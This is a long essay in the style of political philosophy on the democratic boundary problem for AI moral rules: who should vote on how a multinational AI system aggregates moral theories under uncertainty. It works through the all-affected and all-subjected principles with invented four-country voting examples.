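# The democratic boundary problem for AI systems deployed across many countries

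## Who should vote on the moral rules of an AI system used worldwide

The democratic boundary problem is the question of which people have a right to take part in a democratic decision. Political theorists mostly discuss it in relation to states, asking who may vote in a referendum on secession, whether foreign residents should have the franchise, or what say a country should have when its neighbour builds a nuclear power station near the border. An AI system with users in many countries raises the same question. One company, under the law of one state, decides how the system behaves, but people in other states use it or are affected by what it does for others. If the public is to have a say in the system's moral rules, somebody has to decide which people that includes.

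In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked which principles developers should encode in AI and who has the right to decide. He argued that because people's moral beliefs differ so widely, the main task is to find principles they can all regard as fair, whichever moral theory is true. He considered voting as one procedure, since a vote can show both that people have endorsed a principle and that good arguments support it. People might vote on how the system should handle a single contested user request, or more generally on how it should act whenever moral theories disagree.

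### Acting when moral theories disagree

A person can know all the relevant facts and still not know what she ought to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the case of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers, and learning more about malaria will not resolve her doubt. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for not knowing which moral theory is true. A person's credence in a theory is her confidence that it is true, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. A moral aggregation rule combines the verdicts of several theories, along with the credence in each, into one decision.

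Two such rules can disagree in a simple case. Suppose an AI agent that does the purchasing for a farm can either switch to a method that saves the farmer a little money but causes great suffering to animals whose moral standing is in doubt (option a), or leave things as they are (option b). The agent has a credence of 0.9 in theory 1, on which the animals do not count morally, and 0.1 in theory 2, on which they do.

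| | Theory 1 (credence 0.9) | Theory 2 (credence 0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 1 | −20 | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −20) = −1.1 |
| Option b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the favourite-theory rule, the agent follows the theory with the highest credence, which is theory 1, and takes option a. Under the rival rule, maximise expected choiceworthiness, the agent multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds the products and picks the option with the highest total. Option a totals −1.1 and option b totals 0, so the agent picks b and leaves things as they are. With these scores, a credence of only 1 in 21 in theory 2, a little under 5%, is enough for the two options to tie.

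Counting the stakes has intuitive appeal here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a similar example, with a 49% credence that a species matters morally, and calls it reckless to disregard that much probability of a grave wrong. MacAskill and his colleagues add an argument from ordinary risk. Someone deciding whether to eat chicken may be unsure whether chickens are persons without knowing if her doubt is about their experiences, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding how cautious to be. They would therefore treat moral doubt as decision theory already treats factual doubt, weighting outcomes by their probability.

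The favourite-theory rule also has a technical weakness, because its result depends on how finely one divides theories. If we divide theory 1 into ten slightly different versions that agree about the farm, each with a credence of 0.09, theory 2 becomes the favourite at 0.1. The rule then switches to option b, although nobody has changed their mind about anything relevant to the choice. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson once defended the rule but has since given it up. His paper *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that the rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

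People still defend the rule because it never has to compare scores across theories. The total of −1.1 means something only if a unit on theory 1's scale is worth the same as a unit on theory 2's, and it is hard to say what could make that true, particularly when at least one of the theories is false. If the −20 of theory 2 amounted to less than 9 units on theory 1's scale, option a would win. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst available options. In the farm example, this turns −20 into −1, so option a gets 0.8 and both rules choose it. Some theories can't be scored at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that violate the moral law and those that do not, with no figure for how much worse murder is than lying. Even where scores can be compared, a theory with a tiny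 credence can determine the decision. A theory with a credence of 0.01 and a score of −100 for option a is enough to block it.

Some researchers have proposed a form of voting in which moral theories take the place of voters. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes a principle of "Proportional Say" for machines that learn by trial and error. Under this principle, when nobody knows how theories compare, each should have influence in proportion to its credence (how likely it is thought to be correct), whatever the scale of its scores. The paper acknowledges that no deterministic voting system has all the properties one would want, so the designer has to choose which to give up. Gustafsson's objection also applies to several of the methods that avoid comparing theories. The favourite-theory rule looks weaker than its rival on the arguments, but the rival depends on an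 assumption that its critics reject, and a developer who wants a rule today has to choose one before that disagreement is resolved.

### Why some want a political decision

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe a "justificatory gap" that moral uncertainty creates for AI developers. If it were certain which constraints on an AI system were correct, a developer could justify them to anyone by showing that they were correct. Their example of the gap is a personal assistant that will not let its owner buy meat. The owner has to live by a moral standard that he does not share, and nobody can prove to him that it is the right one. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to close the gap by giving everyone whom the constraints affect a say in them, so that the constraints would have legitimate authority over the owner even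 though he disagrees.

It is less clear whether a vote can do this. According to Steingrüber and Baum, the argument works only if an AI system's constraints can coerce people, the coercion is currently unjustified, a democratic procedure can justify it, and deference to moral experts cannot. They find difficulties with all four conditions. The owner of the assistant is hardly coerced if he can switch to another assistant or go to the shop himself. A democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people affected may reject, so the procedure would itself need justification. Experts may also be able to justify the coercion without a vote, by maximising expected choiceworthiness.

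That last reply works less well for this question than for others. A developer can use an aggregation rule to settle a dispute between moral theories with people who accept the rule. But when the dispute is over the rule itself, as it is between the two answers to the farm case, using one of the disputed rules assumes the conclusion. Spreading credence over the aggregation rules does not help, because the developer then needs a rule for combining them, and that rule is also open to doubt. Philosophers disagree about how damaging this is. Some have shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rules converge at higher levels, so that the best option becomes certain even though the best rule does not. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for a commercial AI system.

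Being able to switch products also helps only users. Someone who lives downstream of the farm never chose the assistant and cannot escape its effects by switching to another.

A separate argument for a vote is that it would give better answers. This argument usually relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that they judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters seldom meet these conditions and that the theorem could also support using a large panel of experts. They add that it assumes the moral question has a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that prompted the vote.

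Current training methods still require someone to choose the moral rules. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a written list of principles. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov hold that neither method gives morally controversial outputs enough legitimacy, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary of their article by the research group MINT. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism is misplaced because the methods are techniques for putting constraints into a machine, and they work equally well whether a philosopher or a parliament chose the constraints.

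Two bodies of theory might guide the choice, but neither fits an AI developer well. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, contrast theories of moral uncertainty, which concern what an individual should do, with public reason liberalism, which permits state action only if it can be justified to all reasonable people. Although a company is not a state, a single rule in a widely used system settles matters for more people than most laws do, which is the main reason to treat its adoption as a political act. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, but this still requires deciding who participates.

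### The vote before the vote

The demos is the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Most definitions of democracy take the demos as given. Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón observe that majority rule cannot operate until someone has answered the question "majority of whom?", and they consider it a lasting embarrassment that democratic theory does not address this question.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the democratic boundary problem in 1983 and gave the argument that makes it hard. The argument applies to an AI system as follows.

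1. The public is to vote on which aggregation rule the system follows. To hold the vote, the organisers need a list of voters.
2. Different lists may give different results, so the choice of list matters as much as the vote. If important decisions call for a democratic procedure, this one does too, and the organisers propose a vote on who may vote.
3. That vote also needs a list of voters, and there is the same reason to want a vote on that list.
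4. The sequence has no last member. If the organisers stop at any point, they stop at a list that nobody has voted on.

Whelan concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes over boundaries, and that its advocates should claim less for it. In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022), the philosopher Robert Goodin quotes Whelan's further admission that the results of even an impeccable vote depend on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions that defined the community".

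Some real political disputes are about who should be allowed to vote. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London acted for voters in Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either as gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, but a vote could not have settled their dispute because they disagreed about who should take part in it. A smaller example is Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, in which city residents could vote but commuters who drove in from the suburbs could not.

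Arrhenius rejects Whelan's conclusion. As he had already done in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), he distinguishes between a decision method and the ideal that justifies it. A utilitarian, for example, wants the greatest total well-being and may support elections because they tend to promote it. She can decide who should vote without holding another election, by giving the vote to whichever group would produce the most well-being. People who regard democracy as an ideal in its own right can likewise use that ideal to decide who should vote. Arrhenius finds in it the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

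The reply stops Whelan's regress because the question of who should vote is decided by an argument instead of another vote. But people still disagree about the answer. Others read the democratic ideal as supporting the all-subjected principle, the view that everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say. A developer who has to draw up a list of voters must therefore choose between principles that reasonable people dispute, as it had to before anyone suggested a vote.

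### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates three variables in the boundary problem. Much of the literature treats it only as a question of who should be on the list of voters, which Miller thinks is too narrow. The domain is where and to whom a decision applies. The constituency is who is entitled to take part in making it. The scope is the range of issues that the body may decide. In Miller's example, Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and this need not make the city less democratic. In the ideal case the three fit together, so that a group of people decides matters that are properly theirs for the area that they alone inhabit.

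An AI system is far from that ideal. Its domain is every place where people use it, and arguably every place where its actions have effects. Without a public procedure, its constituency is the company's management. Its scope could be a single aggregation rule or all of the system's conduct.

Miller's scheme implies that adding voters is only one way to correct a bad fit. A developer could instead shrink the domain, by applying a country's chosen rule in that country alone, or shrink the scope, by leaving the most divisive matters off the agenda. How far the domain can shrink depends partly on engineering, and Gabriel doubted that advanced AI would divide neatly along borders. He compared it with the internet, whose basic design principles still matter everywhere despite governments' efforts to shape it locally. Miller prefers units that foster political equality and solidarity, which often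 means existing states.

### One set of opinions, four electorates

An invented example shows how much can depend on the constituency when domain and scope stay fixed. A company in country A, the home state, runs a system with users in A, B and C. Country D has no users, but the system's work for customers elsewhere affects people in D, for instance through the waters they fish. The only question put to the vote is whether the system should maximise expected choiceworthiness (rule X) or follow the favourite theory (rule Y). All adults have an opinion, everyone entitled to vote does so, and users in each country split between X and Y in the same proportions as other adults there.

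| Country | Adults (millions) | Support for X | Users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (home state) | 100 | 60% | 50 |
| B | 60 | 45% | 10 |
| C | 40 | 30% | 5 |
| D (affected, no users) | 100 | 20% | 0 |

The organisers could draw up any of four lists of voters.

| Who votes | Voters (millions) | Votes for X (millions) | Share for X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of A | 100 | 60 | 60% | X |
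| Users in A, B and C | 65 | 36 | 55.4% | X |
| All adults in A, B and C | 200 | 99 | 49.5% | Y |
| All adults in all four countries | 300 | 119 | 39.7% | Y |

Each person's preference is the same in every row. Users favour X because 50 million of the 65 million live in A, whereas A has only half the adults in the three countries where the system operates. Y wins by 2 million votes out of 200 million in A, B and C together, a margin that a modest campaign could reverse. With D included, more than 31 million people would have to change sides to reverse the result.

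Widening the electorate does not always help the people it lets in. Suppose that A admits the adults of B and no one else. Most people in B prefer Y, but X still wins with 87 million of 160 million votes (54.4%). This illustrates Miller's warning against assuming that including a group will move the result in its favour.

The unit of representation also matters. Gabriel asked whether a vote on AI principles should represent individuals or states. If each of the four countries cast one vote based on its own majority, Y would win three to one, and C, with 40 million adults, would count as much as A, with 100 million.

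On the same figures, a preliminary vote on the list is unlikely to help. Suppose the choice is between an electorate of A alone and one of all four countries, and people back whichever list will deliver the rule they want. Then 60% of A's citizens would vote to keep the decision in A, while 60.3% of adults across all four countries would vote to include all four, so each electorate would choose itself. The results would differ if people chose a list on principle, against their own interest in the outcome, but the history that Goodin recounts in Bowman's collection gives little reason to expect that. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, predicted that those who gained the vote would help the rest to gain it too, but the middle-class men who gained it were in no hurry to share it.

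## The view that everyone affected should have a say

The all-affected principle goes back to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all", according to Warren (2024) in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970 and thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. He also saw that it could support claims to vote in another country's elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in United States elections because the results had such serious consequences for them. Dahl advised his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd.

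### Why interests matter more than borders

In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) gives two reasons why people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Without any influence, they cannot count on the decision-makers to consider their interests, and they lose some control over their own lives. Neither reason depends on citizenship. If a decision in one country ruins a person's livelihood in another, she has the same reason to want a say in it as a local person whose livelihood it ruins.

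Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, use the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* as an example. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. Suppose the United States had a good government and stood to gain overall, and its people supported the project. Even a flawless American vote would give no say to the people abroad who faced the storms.

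The same defect would arise if only the citizens of A, the home state in the four-country example, voted on an AI system's moral rule. The governments of B and C could at least regulate the system's use within their borders. D has no users, so its government would have little to regulate and would have to bargain with A or with the company.

Goodin's essay in Bowman's collection explains why electorates follow territory. People once had their most frequent, far-reaching and predictable dealings with their neighbours, so a territorial electorate included most of the people its decisions affected. Goodin argues that now that people have such dealings at a distance, the reason that once justified territorial electorates supports extending the vote beyond them.

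Fung extends the principle from states to companies and other organisations. An employer can restrict a worker's freedom as much as a law can, and Fung doubts that states can still protect their citizens from all such power by legislating. In his version, a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect her important interests. This clearly covers an AI developer whose system serves several countries.

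### Goodin's circle

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin (2007) accepted the principle but argued that, read consistently, it leads to something close to a worldwide electorate. He began by arguing that the most natural reading of the principle is circular.

1. The principle gives a vote to everyone whose interests the decision actually affects.
2. Whom the decision affects depends on which option wins.
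3. Which option wins depends on who votes.
4. The organisers therefore cannot know who was entitled to vote until the vote is over.

In the four-country example, the principle can rule out both A voting alone and A and D voting together. A and D have 100 million adults each. Suppose that the choice between rule X (maximise expected choiceworthiness) and rule Y (follow the favourite theory) affects A in any case but affects D only if X wins. If A votes alone, X wins with 60%, so D is affected and should have had a vote. If both countries vote, X gets 80 million of 200 million votes and Y wins, so D is unaffected and should not have had a vote.

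Now suppose D is affected only if Y wins. If A votes alone, X wins and D was rightly left out. If both vote, Y wins and D was rightly included. This time both lists of voters satisfy the principle, but they produce opposite results.

Goodin's solution is to determine who is affected by looking at the options instead of the result. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015), a critic of the principle, defends this step with a simple case. One option would change only one person's situation, and the other would change only a second person's. Most of us would say that the choice affects the interests of both, whichever option wins, because each stands to gain or lose by it. So everyone whom any option could affect should have a vote, and the organisers can identify them before anyone votes.

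Choosing which options go on the ballot is also a decision, and the options left off could have affected people whom the listed options do not. Goodin therefore extends the vote to "any proposal or any proposal for proposals". Lagerspetz adds that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could always have gone to another, so nearly everyone has a possible interest in nearly every decision. In a sentence that Fung quotes, Goodin concludes that the principle requires "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He admits that this might be wildly impractical and suggests looking for the closest feasible arrangement.

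### From "could be affected" to "should vote"

The circularity shows only that the list of voters must not depend on the result. A much shorter list, of everyone whom X or Y would probably affect significantly, would also meet that condition. Goodin needs his further point about the agenda to extend the list to the whole world.

That point has some force when a company writes the ballot. Suppose the developer leaves off an option under which its system would refuse to work for fleets that fish in D's waters. If neither X nor Y affects those waters, the people of D drop off the list because of a decision they had no part in. This seems to be a reason to give them a say in what goes on the ballot, but it is harder to see why it is also a reason to give them a vote between two options that don't affect them.

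Others deny that the circle is a serious problem. Fung imagines two neighbouring towns, neither of which makes decisions that harm the other. If the border moved by a few blocks, each town would have slightly different voters and make slightly different decisions, but either border would satisfy the principle. He argues that the principle can be coherent without picking out a single correct electorate. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) also defends the "actually affected" reading against Goodin's charge of incoherence.

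Fung's reply works well when two lists satisfy the principle. When no list does, he would adjust the membership over time, adding people when an organisation's decisions begin to affect them. In the example of A and D, these adjustments could go on forever. D joins after X wins, helps Y to win, loses its vote because Y does not affect it, and X wins again. The word "regularly" in Fung's version helps to prevent this cycle, because a company that often makes decisions affecting D would have to keep D as a member whatever the result of a single vote. It helps less if one vote fixes the system's moral rule for years.

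Goodin also argues that a list of voters can never be too long. People with nothing at stake, he says, will vote more or less at random, so their votes will cancel out and leave the decision to those who do. Lagerspetz tests this on a case where 1,000 affected people vote alongside a million unaffected ones. Lagerspetz objects that real voters also act on prejudice, on trivial or mistaken interests, and on preferences about how other people should live.

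Even random votes would not cancel exactly. If a million unaffected people vote by tossing a coin, the margin between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters. The 1,000 affected people would then lose about one time in six, even if they all voted the same way. If they split 600 to 400, the side with 600 would lose about four times in ten. Adding unaffected people to the list can therefore overturn what most affected people want, even though the principle is supposed to protect them.

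Lagerspetz doubts that the principle can serve, as Arrhenius proposes, as an ideal to approximate as closely as is feasible, because we have no way to tell how close an electorate comes to it. A utilitarian at least has a single quantity to measure. If a vote of all humanity is impossible, a vote of one country is not necessarily better than a vote of one town, because the reasons that ruled out the largest group may also count against the next largest.

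### Whom an AI system's moral rule affects

An AI system affects some people because they use it. It affects others because it acts on them or handles information about them, as when an employer uses it to screen job applications. It affects a third group only through markets or politics, for example by changing the price of what they sell or the advice a government receives before it makes a law. All three groups can have a great deal at stake in whether a company deploys the system, but they may have much less at stake in its moral aggregation rule.

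In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) measure a person's stake separately for each pair of options, because someone may care greatly about the choice between the first and second options but hardly at all about the choice between the second and third. If the options are no deployment, deployment with rule X and deployment with rule Y, this method helps separate a person's stake in whether the system is deployed from their stake in which rule it follows.

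| Person | Stake in whether the company deploys the system | Stake in X or Y |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer whose AI agent does the purchasing (user) | The agent takes over part of his work | The rule decides whether the agent switches to the cheaper but crueller method |
| An applicant whom the system screens for a job (non-user) | Software assesses her instead of a person | The rule matters if moral theories disagree about how to treat applicants like her |
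| A clerk whose employer replaces her with the system (reached through the labour market) | She loses her job | Probably none, as she loses it under either rule |
| A rival farmer abroad who does not use the system (reached through the food market) | Competitors become more efficient | Prices fall further if many agents switch to the cheaper method |

The choice of rule can therefore affect people in all three groups, but very unevenly. Most requests to an AI system raise no conflict between moral theories, so X and Y lead to the same action. When they lead to different actions, the user is usually the first to notice. A job applicant may never learn that the rule made a difference to her, although one hiring decision could affect her more deeply than a year of use affects most users. The rule affects the rival farmer only because a great many agents follow it.

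Scale is the main reason for including this last group. One farm's purchases would not move the price of meat, but a rule that thousands of farms follow might. The same could happen in politics if officials in many ministries asked one system similar questions and got answers that leaned the same way. The organisers would find it very hard to trace such effects to named individuals, so in practice they would have to admit whole populations, such as all the adults of D.

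The number of these people who belong on the list depends on what counts as being affected. Warren limits the principle to interests that are essential to developing one's abilities and governing one's own life. By that test, the rival farmer qualifies if she is likely to lose her farm, but a shopper who pays a few pence more for meat does not. Fung leaves open which interests are important enough. Goodin's version removes the distinction between the aggregation rule and deployment, because someone could always propose not to deploy the system. The clerk would therefore get a vote on the rule after all.

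### More say for those with more at stake

It seems odd to give one vote each to people who are affected so unevenly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person with no stake gets no power, so the same principle determines who votes and how much each vote counts. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their flourishing, and strong feelings alone do not qualify. Brighouse and Fleurbaey still favour equal votes in national elections, where they think citizens have roughly equal stakes. They also point out that every existing election uses unequal weights, since it gives citizens a weight of one and outsiders a weight of zero.

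Their argument is partly about respect. Equal votes can leave a small group with a great deal at stake at the mercy of a large group with little at stake. They also prove a theorem about results. Suppose an option makes two people better off by 1 unit each and a third worse off by 5. With equal votes, it passes by two to one. If each vote is weighted by the size of the voter's gain or loss, it fails by 5 to 2, which is the better result if we want the greatest total benefit.

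The general version uses a function f that can give extra importance to benefits for the worst off. Let I(x) be how well option x serves a person's interests. That person's weight in a choice between x and y is the absolute difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes according to their own interests, the option with the higher sum of f(I) across all voters wins. Because the weighted vote ranks options by a single total, it also avoids the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority rule, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

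Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that organisers who already know everyone's stakes may still need to hold a vote, because they may know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers. For instance, the organisers might know that a system's advice on fishing matters a great deal to families on a coast, but still have to ask those families what they want.

In the four-country example, suppose the organisers judge that an adult in B or C has half as much at stake as an adult in A, and an adult in D has a tenth as much.

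| Country | Adults (millions) | Weight per adult | Weighted votes (millions) | Weighted votes for X (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 13.5 |
| C | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| D | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| All four | 300 | | 160 | 81.5 |

X wins with 50.9% of the weighted vote, up from 39.7% when all 300 million adults had equal votes, although nobody has changed their mind or lost the vote altogether. The result also depends heavily on D's weight. At 0.15 the two rules tie, and at 0.2 Y wins, with X at 49.1%. Someone might argue that the weights should be reversed, since people in D depend on fishing for a living while most people in A use the system for routine office work. With a weight of 1 for D and 0.5 for the other three, X gets less than 35%.

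If votes are weighted by stakes, whoever measures the stakes can decide the result. Lagerspetz makes this objection to all weighted voting schemes. They assume that people already agree on what the issues are, whose interests are involved, how much each person has at stake and how to balance it all fairly, but political disputes are mostly about these things. He recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Defenders of such systems could say that people with more property had more at stake.

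Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reject that measure of stakes. Their own measure comes from a theory of justice and might well give more weight to the poor. This is a fair answer to the history, but it causes particular trouble in a vote on how to act when moral theories disagree, because the organisers would need a disputed moral theory to set the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want trustees to represent those who cannot vote for themselves, and they suggest that these might include animals. In the farm example, the animals have no stake on theory 1 and the largest stake of anyone on theory 2. Before the organisers could decide how many votes to give the animals' trustees, they would have to settle how to act under moral uncertainty, which is what the vote was meant to decide.

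Warren finds the reasoning for proportional power compelling but does not think the public would accept votes weighted that way. People regard an equal vote as public recognition of their equal worth, and he expects them to see unequal votes as creating different classes of citizen. He would keep votes equal and let other kinds of influence vary with what people have at stake, as when parents have more say in a school than other taxpayers do.

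### The rejected suitors

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the principle in 1974. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her decision will greatly affect all four, as well as anyone else who hopes to marry one of them. Yet nobody thinks the suitors should vote on whom she marries.

Fung replies that the principle applies to organisations, not to individuals making intimate decisions about their own lives. Warren explains why the suitors have no claim. People are given a say so that they can govern their own lives, and a vote on someone else's marriage would defeat that purpose. Fung and Warren thus defend a restricted version of the principle, but they concede that being affected by a decision, even deeply, is not always enough to earn a vote on it. The philosopher Andreas Bengtson goes further and argues that the principle lacks a foundation.

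Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, agrees that the woman in Nozick's example should decide whom to marry, but points out that other people had already limited her options through the law. When Nozick was writing, she could not have married another woman. It is much more plausible that everyone affected should have a say in such public rules than in the private choices made within them.

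AI systems involve both individual choices and general rules. What a user has for dinner is up to her, even if her choice disappoints the local butcher. A rule that decides for millions of users whether their assistants will buy meat is closer to a marriage law, and the company cannot claim that the rule is a private matter, as the woman in Nozick's example can claim about her choice of husband. Nozick's example is still relevant to people who organise a vote on such a rule. If the winning rule would stop users from making choices that are properly their own, the mistake was to put that rule to a vote, and including more voters would not correct it. Carens similarly thinks justice rules out some immigration policies no matter who takes part in the decision.

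### The size of the electorate

Whelan objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Fung accepts that it would, but points out that people already belong to many overlapping groups, such as unions, school councils and local authorities, each of which gives them influence over something different. He prefers this to a world government, in which each person would have some influence over everything but too little to matter. Warren likewise thinks Goodin's conclusion becomes absurd only if everyone affected, however slightly, gets an equal vote.

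The objection from size is weaker for a single AI rule than for government in general. A worldwide vote on one question would not need a world parliament, although some people have proposed such assemblies. It also would not dilute individual influence much more than national elections already do. A single voter has very little chance of changing the result, whether the electorate is the 300 million adults of the four countries or the 100 million in A. Informing voters is a more serious problem. Most would need someone to explain the difference between X and Y, and whoever wrote the explanation would have considerable influence over the result.

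### A say without a vote

Fung and Warren both avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that people can have a say without a vote. Fung describes four kinds of influence, using workers' wages as an example. Workers can bargain with their employer, or they can vote for politicians who will pass a minimum wage law. They also have some influence without doing anything if a generous welfare state allows them to turn down bad jobs, or if local opinion expects employers to pay well. He holds that every organisation should offer at least one of these kinds of influence to everyone it regularly or deeply affects.

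For an AI developer, bargaining might mean negotiating with an association of fishers from D. People in D could also elect a government that would raise the matter in an international body. Users have some influence because they can leave. Thomas Christiano explores this idea in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), treating the ability to take part in voluntary exchange as one way of giving people power over what affects them. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that leaving conveys less information than speaking. A company that loses a customer may not learn that its moral rule was the reason.

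Lagerspetz, who rejects the principle as a way of defining the demos, accepts a weaker right to be heard. An organisation whose decisions significantly affect people may owe them information, consultation, a way to complain and sometimes a reconsideration. Such a right would suit the job applicant in the table, who could use it to find out why the system rejected her and to have a person look at her case again. One vote among hundreds of millions on how to combine moral theories would be of little use to her.

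Organisations may, however, listen most to those who pay them. Fung cites a study by Hans Peter Schmitz, Paloma Raggo and Tosca Bruno-van Vijfeijken in which leaders of international charities said that they should answer to the people they served, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members. An AI company with investors and paying customers is unlikely to do better without outside pressure. Fung also warns that influence alone is not democratic control, since even dictators hold back from some things for fear of an uprising.

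Consultation also leaves open the original question of who should decide. If the people of D have been heard and still want Y while the citizens of A want X, somebody has to choose between the two rules. Fung and Warren make the all-affected principle far more workable by separating a say from a vote, but a developer that follows their advice still needs another principle for determining whose votes should count.

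## The view that everyone subjected to the rule should have a say

Supporters of the all-subjected principle hold that a person can claim a vote on a decision if it binds or coerces her, but not if it merely affects her interests. Miller gives the example of companies bidding for a government contract. Their employees may have a great deal of money at stake, but nobody thinks they should help choose the winner. The same goes for job applicants. The selection committee owes each of them impartial consideration, which it could hardly give if they were members.

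People who live under a government's laws have to follow many rules under threat of punishment, whether or not they agree with them, and these rules make some ways of life possible and prevent others. Miller thinks this puts people at risk of domination. A right to speak and vote on the rules gives them some protection, though it is never complete.

Suppose a baker goes out of business, either because a supermarket has opened across the border or because her own government has banned baking at night. Her loss could be the same either way, but in the second case her government has given her an order and will fine her if she disobeys. Supporters of the principle think that people who give orders have to justify them to those who must obey, and that the supermarket owes the baker no such justification. They draw on the idea, found in Rousseau and Kant, that free people must give laws to themselves.

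The contrast between being subject to a rule and being affected by it is less convincing when the effects are severe. A family whose fields flood because of another country's climate project might have preferred having to obey that country's parking laws. Goodin and Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, point out that subjection is arguably just one way of being affected. If so, defenders of the principle have to explain why the other ways don't entitle people to a vote. Miller himself finds the principle too narrow in some cases. If the residents' association on his street plants trees and repaints buildings, it doesn't bind or coerce him, but he thinks he should surely have a say.

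### Coercion and legal duty

Who should have a vote under this principle depends on what counts as subjection. In one version, which Andrić (2020) distinguishes, a person should have a vote if and only if the decision legally binds her. In another, she should have a vote if and only if it coerces her. Most laws do both, but Sweden's law against jaywalking carries no fine, so it binds pedestrians without coercing them. People can also be coerced without any law, as in a highway robbery.

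The political scientist Ludvig Beckman, also in Bowman's collection, concludes from cases like these that law does not depend on coercion. He defines a law as a rule of conduct within a system that also has rules for changing its rules and a body that settles disputes about them. States, companies, trade unions and sports clubs all have such systems. Table manners do not qualify, because nobody enacts them. If the guests at a dinner party agreed on a way to decide the rules of etiquette and chose someone to interpret them, they would be making law in Beckman's sense, and all the guests would have a claim to take part. He treats this claim as a strong presumption that other reasons can defeat.

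States also claim authority over people abroad. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, prohibits anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists. Goodin, who had already used the all-affected principle to argue for a nearly worldwide electorate, argues that such laws support the same conclusion. If having a legal duty entitles a person to a vote, everyone in the world should vote on any law that claims to bind everyone. Foreign courts may never prosecute most of these people, but the law still binds them, just as the law against murder binds people who will never kill anyone.

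This view can be hard to apply even to an ordinary domestic law. Goodin and Arrhenius imagine a Swedish law that bars anyone living in Sweden from running a betting website, and that law can be read in two ways.

- **Narrow:** if a person lives in Sweden, she has a duty not to run a betting website.
- **Wide:** everyone has a duty not to run a betting website while living in Sweden.

A law that applies to anyone in Sweden can be read narrowly, so that it gives Australians no duty, or widely, so that they have a duty and fulfil it by staying in Australia. On the wide reading, the principle that everyone subjected to a rule should have a say would give Australians a vote. But if we read every condition in a law narrowly, only drivers should vote on seat belts, and only polluters should vote on pollution, while the people who drink the water should not. Supporters can avoid both results by reading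 conditions about territory narrowly and all others widely, which gives everyone in Sweden a vote on every Swedish law. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this assumes the territorial electorate that the principle was supposed to justify. A rule that applies to "anyone who uses the system" can likewise be read as covering only current users or everybody who might sign up one day.

Miller replies that a formal claim of authority is not enough, because subjection matters only when it shapes a person's life. Few people outside the United States knew before reading Goodin that they could face American charges for things they might do. Miller thinks states should stop making such laws unless self-defence requires them, and should cooperate against crime. Goodin and Arrhenius doubt that anyone can say how much subjection is enough without asking how much the laws affect people, which brings back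 the rival principle. Supporters could accept this and require both a binding rule and a serious effect on the person's life, but they could then no longer claim that their test is much more precise than the one it replaces.

### Whether borders coerce outsiders

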